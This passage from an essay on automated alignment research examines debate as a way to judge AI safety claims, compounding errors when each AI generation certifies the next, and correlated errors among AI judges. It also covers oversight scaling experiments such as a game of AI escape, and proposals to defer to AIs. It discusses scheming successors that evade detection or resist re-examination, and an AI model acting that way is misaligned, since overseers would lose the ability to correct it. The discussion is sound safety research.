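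The second study was a smaller follow-up in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed about AI worked together for eight weeks to find out why. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) gives the median forecasts for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers:

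| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 experts | 11 experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Forecast before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Forecast after | 0.12% | 20% |

The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Argument was not the only cause, since three of the six members of that group who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

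A forecast of 0.1% leaves little room to move in percentage points, so odds are a fairer measure of change. The sceptics' odds of a catastrophe rose by a factor of 1.2, while the concerned group's fell by a quarter, from 1:3 to 1:4. A neutral reader who started at 50% would have ended at about 55% if she had reacted as strongly as the sceptics, and at about 43% if she had reacted as strongly as the concerned group. The sceptics' low starting point therefore doesn't explain why they moved so little.

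Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement wasn't simply a misunderstanding. They also agreed on more than one might expect. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or a large fall in population, and the concerned group gave 40%. They disagreed mainly about when and how such an outcome might happen. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans in 2450 as the main force shaping the future, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

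Some of the disagreement came from specific beliefs about questions such as how often AIs would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond. But the groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future.

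This last difference is a particular problem for debate, because a debate about a research agenda consists mostly of such arguments. A judge who distrusts them may have good reason to, since each step can introduce an error. But she won't change her mind about an agenda just because one side has argued better.

The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views. The best question the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would discover, by 2030, that an AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Many of the questions that mattered most to one group mattered little to the other.

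In other sciences, researchers who disagree sometimes design a study together to settle the matter. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked participants in such studies whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated, often because each side had learned when its theory applied. These are self-reports, and the disputes weren't about AI alignment. Still, they suggest that opponents often move only a little even when they can collect new data. A failure to agree about AI therefore isn't strong evidence that one side had nothing useful to say.

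### Whether the audience learned anything

AI debate can succeed even if neither debater persuades the other, just as a trial can succeed while the lawyers still disagree, as long as the jury reaches the right verdict. The important evidence is therefore about how these debates affected their readers, and there is much less of it than evidence about whether the debaters persuaded each other.

Some of the evidence is anecdotal. An Econlib blogger who read the 2008 debate agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually. But he was surprised that Hanson took the possibility of superintelligence so seriously, and argued that observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination. He judged the debate by a standard he already had, much as the sceptical forecasters did. Astral Codex Ten published a series of articles that helped other readers follow the 2021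 conversations, but nobody measured whether those readers' forecasts became more accurate.

At a public event at Harvard University in March 2026, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, of the physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. For instance, he asked whether language models might be easier to align than other AIs because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions at the end.

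*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. The question was how likely AI is to cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power for humanity if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had heard little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate, nobody lowered theirs, and the average rose 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight didn't change their estimate and two lowered it.

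So third parties can change their views considerably when opponents don't, at least if the subject is fairly new to them. But nobody knows the right answer, so the study can't show that the newcomers became more accurate. They also gained the most confidence. Soares spoke first and defended his own book, while Kestin passed on other people's objections, so the newcomers may have followed the side that had the better chance to make its case. The audience had chosen to attend, and one of the study's two authors was the speaker.

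The experts may have changed their views so little because they were stubborn, or because they had already heard everything Soares and Kestin said, in which case they were right not to change them much. A laboratory faces the same uncertainty when it picks judges, because a newcomer is easier to inform but also easier to mislead.

### How much this says about debate between AIs

These long human debates count against using debate to judge alignment research because the participants were able and well informed and had plenty of time. Hanson and Yudkowsky spent years on their dispute, and the median sceptic in the 2023 study spent 80 hours. If judges only needed longer explanations or more patient teachers, some of these people should have got much closer to agreement than they did.

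The blog debates and the MIRI conversations differed from AI debate in several ways that weaken the comparison. They had no neutral judge and no prize for winning. Participants could change the subject or leave an objection unanswered, whereas in AI debate an unanswered objection can lose the debate. They also had public reputations to protect, which can make it harder to admit being wrong. The lack of a reward can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 2022 tournament paid participants for persuasive reasons and they still hardly changed their views.

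The famous debates are also a biased sample. People don't hold a 700-page debate about a question that a good argument settles quickly, so these debates are the ones in which argument had the least success. They therefore provide little evidence about how many questions argument could settle. A laboratory would use debate to judge many ordinary claims about alignment research, and some of those would be much easier to settle.

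AI debaters would also be tireless. Christiano changed his Olympiad forecast after looking up past exams, and an AI could find such facts within minutes for each point in dispute. Some evidence suggests that this helps with stubborn beliefs. Earlier work cited in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that a conversation with an AI that offered evidence against a person's particular conspiracy theory substantially and lastingly weakened the belief. People who seem immune to argument may just not have met anyone who knew the relevant facts. The experiments with human judges described earlier, which used questions with known answers, provide similar evidence.

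But most conspiracy theories are about things that have already happened, so the AI can find evidence against them. In the 2023 study, the two groups understood each other's arguments and still disagreed about how quickly the world changes and how much to trust a long chain of reasoning. An AI could give a judge more examples of slow and fast change, but she would still have to decide which of them advanced AI will resemble. The results of human debates are a good reason to expect that many judges will keep their original views on such questions even when the debaters are better.

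AI debaters could still do better than people at finding testable disagreements. Yudkowsky and Christiano found only one that was sharp, and it was about a field in which neither had worked. A laboratory could ask its debaters to propose experiments and its judges to write down beforehand how each result would change their estimates, as Christiano did for the Olympiad. It shouldn't expect one experiment to resolve much of a disagreement, since the best question that 22 people found in eight weeks would close only about 5% of the gap between them, and the answer may not come until 2030.

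## How errors build up when each generation of AI certifies the next

A laboratory that hands alignment research to AI has to make a new overall safety assessment for every generation of AI it builds. Each assessment relies partly on work by the previous generation, so a mistake in one can undermine all the later ones.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving describe a chain in which each AI agent helps to assess the next. People first have to establish that an initial system, Agent 0, isn't scheming. The paper uses "scheming" more broadly than Carlsmith does, to mean the covert and strategic pursuit of any hidden objective. Agent 0 and its human colleagues then study Agent 1 and estimate how likely it is to be scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the laboratory deploys Agent 1, which helps to assess Agent 2. People do a smaller share of the work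 each time. The hope is that if each agent is only slightly more capable than its predecessor, the predecessor can always do the research needed to align it.

When an agent will do research, Bowkis and colleagues say its assessors must also estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the agent's successor. If nobody can evaluate the agent's papers, people can't rely on them to certify the successor, even if the agent is honest.

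The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly warns that developers must recheck their guarantees when a revised system starts choosing its own successors. Theorists have studied how an agent could justify trusting a successor it can't fully simulate, but the formal results on whether goals survive self-modification concern idealised agents.

### The arithmetic of ten certifications

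Suppose each certification has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent. The chance that ten in a row are right is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

If each of ten generations of AI has a 99% chance of certifying the next correctly, the chance that all ten certifications are right is about 90%. To raise that to 99%, each certification would need to have about a 99.9% chance of being right. Nobody has measured how often these certifications are right.

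The errors probably won't be independent. If all ten assessments use one method, and there is a 95% chance that it works for every generation, the chance that all ten are right is 95%. At the other extreme, if no two errors occurred together, the ten 5% risks would add up to 50%, and all ten assessments would be right only half the time.

Errors with a common cause therefore make an unbroken chain more likely than the simple calculation suggests, but they also make a broken chain harder to notice. The researchers assessing Agent 5 may discover what everyone missed about Agent 4 if the errors are independent, but they will miss it if they use the same faulty method.

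The error rate may also change along the chain. If it starts at 5% and halves with each generation, the chance that all ten certifications are right is about 90%. If it instead rises by one percentage point per generation, from 5% to 14%, that chance is only 37%. Optimists expect something like the first case because better researchers should make better assessments, but Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to fear the second.

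### Errors that no AI intends

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with research that looks convincing but contains serious errors nobody has noticed. This could happen even if every AI involved meant well. They set aside sabotage by a scheming agent. They also set aside the case where nobody finds a way to align the next agent, because the laboratory would at least know that it had failed.

The argument begins with the hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks described earlier, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A safety assessment depends on several of these tasks. Researchers can't give an advanced AI a real chance to cause serious harm and see what it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on deliberately misaligned models, and judge what the results imply about the real system. They also have to combine many pieces of evidence whose errors may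 be connected, and decide which lines of research deserve more work.

If people train an AI on their own flawed judgements of such tasks, it will make mistakes that they are unlikely to catch. Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why those of AI researchers may be harder to spot:

1. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain are mostly the kind that reviewers miss.
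2. AIs may make mistakes that no person would. For example, a research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and thereby tell the model under test what the test is for.
3. Copies of an AI share their weights, training data and training methods, so their papers are more likely to contain the same error.
4. AIs can produce far more research, which creates more hidden connections between results and puts reviewers under pressure to hurry.
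5. The solutions may rest on arguments people can't follow, because they use unfamiliar concepts or rules of thumb learned from vast amounts of data.

In the early stages, agents would mostly run experiments and try to improve scores, while people chose the measures and assembled the safety assessment. Later, agents would also invent the measures. A flaw in a measure would then affect all the research aimed at improving scores on it.

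The final step in the argument is that a laboratory may not get a chance to correct its mistake safely. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the aether. They gave up the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905. The mistake did little harm in the decades it took to correct. An overly optimistic safety assessment, however, could lead a laboratory to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone found the error.

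Some parts of this argument have more evidence than others. In the mathematics experiment described earlier, a model trained on a judge's verdicts earned more and more reward while its accuracy fell, which is the effect described in the first reason. The fifth reason is still a prediction, and Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how likely the failure is. Their argument shows that a developer can't infer safety from seeing no errors, but a programme run entirely by people would have some of the same weaknesses and be much slower.

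### Ten papers that share an assumption

Suppose Agent N writes ten papers, each giving a different reason to think that Agent N+1 is safe, and each paper has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is

0.3^10 ≈ 0.000006,

or about six in a million. Now suppose all ten papers rely on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, all ten are wrong. The risk is then at least 10%, about 17,000 times as high. Each paper could still have the same 30% chance of being wrong, so someone who reviewed the papers separately might notice no difference.

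Agent N+1 might still be safe if all ten papers were wrong, but the laboratory would have no sound evidence that it was.

Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example without numbers, in which ten papers all assume the persona selection model, the theory that an AI assistant is roughly a character that the underlying language model has learned to play. The papers could use different experiments and report them accurately, but if the theory were false, it would still lead all ten to wrong conclusions.

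Shared errors do more harm among the ten papers than in the chain of certifications. The chain fails if even one certification is wrong, so it is more likely to hold if errors tend to occur together. The ten papers are meant to back each other up, which they can't do if one false assumption makes them all wrong.

Agents, human reviewers and research methods can all introduce shared errors. Some are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique. Others don't show up even if someone compares every pair of papers. Suppose two papers are each wrong half the time, independently of each other, and a third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. The errors in any two of the papers are then independent, yet all three papers are wrong a quarter of the time, instead of the eighth that full independence would give.

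The connections can also change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't will fail at the same time.

There is already evidence that AI judges share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. Their main group had ten judges, made from five open models with two styles of prompt each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206, which gives an effective number of independent judges of

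10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5.

Counting each vote as independent evidence when comparing two sets of answers produced a significant difference in up to 28% of comparisons where a proper test showed none.

More capable judges made fewer mistakes but shared more of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91 to 93% accurate on one set of questions, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the same formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, although they came from different companies.

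*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. If this continues, later generations of AI will be more accurate individually, but checking with a second model will help less. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were more independent when they mixed frontier models with weaker ones. Adding five weaker judges to six frontier judges roughly doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. On general questions, however, a majority vote of this mixed group was slightly less accurate than a majority vote of only GPT, Claude and Grok.

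Choosing the better of two answers is much simpler than writing a safety assessment, so these figures don't apply directly to that task. But they show that a laboratory can't assume that models from different companies make independent errors.

### Why debate doesn't yet combine the evidence

According to Bowkis and colleagues, debate runs into two problems when people use it on an overall safety assessment.

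As in the debate about probes, some parts of the claim will be matters of judgement on which experts disagree. Bowkis and colleagues think breaking up the claim is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but whether this holds for alignment research is an open question.

Even if the judge gets every part of an argument right, she may combine the parts wrongly. This can't happen in a deductive argument, where the conclusion must be true if all the parts are. In the example of the ten papers, the judge could correctly find that each has a 30% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong could still be anything from zero to 30%, depending on how their errors are correlated, and a debate about a single paper can't narrow that range.

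A critic has to notice the shared assumption before pointing it out, and a critic that is a copy of the agent that wrote the papers may take that assumption for granted too.

One possible remedy from safety-case engineering is a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that shows which claims depend on which others, and how strongly. It makes an assessment's assumptions about independence visible so that reviewers can challenge them, but it can include only the connections that someone has thought of.

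Another remedy is to rely on fewer papers. A laboratory could ask an agent to pick the most important ones, but it would have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could instead write a few new studies designed to capture the lessons of the whole body of research. To score these studies, a separate agent would read only them and try to predict the original papers' conclusions. People could examine this small collection much more carefully. But if all the original papers share a false assumption, the new ones could reproduce it and still get a perfect score.

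Bowkis and colleagues propose finding out which methods work by testing whether agents can predict groups of related events, which requires estimating how the events are connected. Their other tests resemble Carlsmith's and Leike's, because the experimenters either know the right answer or tell an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers.

*Preparing for Automated Alignment* makes a similar proposal, which is to give safety researchers faulty AI output without warning them. If they missed simple flaws, nobody should expect them to catch subtle ones. Its author now thinks that this research plan mostly doesn't work in its current form, though a similar one might.

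A laboratory could also rely on generalisation, as Carlsmith suggests. For example, it could train agents to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that they become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, an agent could become very good at predicting their results without learning anything useful.

### How success falls as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well oversight works in a chain where weaker AIs oversee stronger ones. They had language models of different abilities play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a killer among them. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a hidden flaw in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to keep an AI from escaping from a fictional company. In the fourth game, the overseer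 judges a three-round debate.

Engels and colleagues rated the players with the Elo system used in chess, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about 9% of the time. They then measured how skill in each game rises with general ability, for which they used ratings from a website where people compare chatbots' answers. From this they estimated the chance of successfully overseeing an AI 400 points more capable than the first overseer, using the best number of intermediate steps:

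| Game | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

At this gap, the judge in a debate is hardly more accurate than a coin toss. Debate still has a far higher success rate than the other games because a judge who guesses is right half the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the others. As the gap grows, success in debate approaches 50%, while success in the other games keeps falling.

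One encouraging result from the debate game was that judges got better as their general ability rose, but more capable debaters weren't better at misleading them. This was true for three of the four sets of questions. On the fourth, neither the judge's ability nor the debater's made much difference. Each set had only 20 questions.

All these estimates are rough. The ratings of the models in the study spanned only 274 points, so any estimate for a 400-point gap is an extrapolation. The models were also from early 2025 or before, and they deceived the overseer only because they were instructed to.

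The theory behind the estimates helps to explain when small steps are useful. Suppose both overseers and opponents gain one point of skill for every point of general ability. If the total gap is g, the number of steps is n, and an overseer has an advantage of a points over an equally capable opponent, the chance that every step succeeds is

[1 / (1 + 10^((g/n − a)/400))]^n.

For a gap of 800 points, this gives:

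| Number of steps | Overseer beats an equal 99% of the time (a = 800) | Overseer beats an equal half the time (a = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 83% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 88% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 78% | Almost 0 |

Dividing the capability gap between overseer and AI into smaller steps helps only when overseeing an equally capable AI is already easy. Even then, too many steps do harm, because each one adds another chance of failure. If overseeing an equal succeeds no more than half the time, dividing the gap makes failure more likely.

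In Mafia, Wargames and debate, overseers gained more skill from added ability than their opponents did, so larger gaps in ability required more steps. In the coding game, opponents gained more, and extra steps helped only over a limited range. Engels and colleagues treat the steps as separate games but acknowledge that connections between real steps could make errors accumulate or shrink.

### Sonnet 5 works on Opus 4.8

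Anthropic has tested one step of such a chain with its own models. In the August 2026 study described earlier, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on a general index of AI capability, and the Opus model scored 158. The early version had received some training related to alignment, but not most of what Anthropic gives its models before release.

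Sonnet 5 tried to simultaneously reduce all ten kinds of bad behaviour in the study. It could create training data but not invent new training methods. Automated audits like those in the main study measured the results. A solution was rejected if it made any of the ten problems significantly worse, made the model more aware of being tested, or made it refuse more harmless requests.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and reached 65% on the audits' alignment score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

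This is a good sign for the plan because a less capable model did nearly as well as the company's own process on a stronger one, and did so quickly. But 65% is the best of more than 50 scores, so it is probably somewhat too high. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only the ten measured failures and doesn't directly apply to overall alignment. They also didn't test whether the improvement survives a lot of further training on other tasks.

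The experiment tested only part of what Agent N has to do. Sonnet 5 improved its successor's score on measures that people had chosen, but it didn't have to decide whether those measures were enough to call the successor safe.

Chen and colleagues also expect this kind of work to slow down. Short training runs let the agents in the main study try hundreds of ideas. But some harder failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, and researchers may need many of these long runs to see them reliably. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

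### Clymer's conditions for handing over

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argued in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025) that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They only have to replace themselves safely with AIs that can continue the work. He proposed two conditions under which handing over a task would be safer than keeping people in charge of it:

- The AIs are more capable than the people they replace in every respect that matters for the task.
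- The AIs are about as safe as they appear to be, so that they will stay at least as safe as those people until the task is done.

Developers could check the first condition by using the AIs for several months, and by removing a year or two of safety research from their training data to see whether they rediscover it. Clymer expected the second to be harder to verify. A developer could argue that the AIs are aligned and will work to stay that way, or that they watch one another so closely that they can't misbehave together unnoticed. Rewards for safe behaviour might also help. The developer could also have AIs study the question under human supervision until more study seemed unlikely to change the answer.

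Clymer's two conditions compare AIs with people, who also make mistakes and leak secrets, so the conditions are easier to meet than a demand for absolute safety. But if people in the same position would probably fail too, an AI could meet both conditions and still be too dangerous to put in charge.

In the discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to give them good ones. Clymer agreed that training an AI to say what people want to hear wouldn't work. He suggested starting with an AI that faithfully imitates a top researcher working for three months. Copies of it would build and check an imitation of the same researcher working for six months, which would help build one working for twelve, and so on, so that each imitation would have to judge only a small change.

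Each step doubles the time, so twelve steps get from three months of work to about a thousand years. If each step had an independent 95% chance of success, all twelve would succeed about 54% of the time.

Clymer conceded that errors might build up if nobody looked for them, but said that faithful imitations of a careful researcher would look. He compared alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the middle after a small push but goes over the edge after a large one. He said he didn't know whether real AI systems would behave like this.

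Yudkowsky compared the scheme to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on. Clymer answered that the chain passes on trust rather than control, since the people at the start couldn't restrain the AIs at the end. Another participant objected that many copies working for a short time can't always replace one mind working for a long time, and that combining safe parts doesn't generally produce a safe whole. Clymer replied that he had chosen the scheme because it was simple to discuss, and that he didn't expect developers to use it.

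Clymer also thought that, for a group of AIs to stay safe without people, one AI's failures should resemble another AI's no more than they resemble a person's. Otherwise a single bad argument could persuade every copy, when a person in the group might have objected. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that this will be hard to achieve, even with models from several companies. But their judges made mistakes about which answer was better, and AIs that share such mistakes might still not all adopt the same bad goal.

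### Successors that are better aligned than their makers

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a hoped-for "Basin of Good Deference", in which AIs are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors better in all three respects. The first AIs then don't have to be perfect, because each generation fixes some of the remaining faults. This corresponds to the case in which the error rate halves with each generation.

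People could also keep doing the parts that AIs do badly. For example, if the first AIs were trustworthy in everything except strategy, people could make the strategic decisions until a later generation could take over. Such checks are useful only while people can follow the work. Once thousands of agents finish research every day, a person who approves each release may be doing so without reading it.

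If the handover starts well, the author gives the AIs a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with only about a month's lead over other dangers. This is an informal guess, and the essay mostly assumes that somebody has already ensured that the first AIs aren't scheming. The author is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but isn't sure how easy it is to reach. The author also acknowledges that people can't effectively check an AI's work on making later handovers go well, so they may find it hard to tell whether the first AIs are good enough to be in the basin.

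A chain of certifications is more reliable if later work corrects some errors in time. Suppose each certification has a 5% chance of being wrong, but the next generation finds and repairs four out of five mistakes before they do harm. The effective error rate falls to 1%, and the chance of getting safely through ten generations rises from 60% to about 90%.

Later work can repair some kinds of errors more easily than others. If Agent 4 honestly overrated a training method, Agent 5 may find the mistake, and Agent 4 would have no reason to resist the correction. But if people and Agent 3 wrongly concluded that Agent 4 wasn't scheming, Agent 4 will help decide whether anyone re-examines that conclusion.
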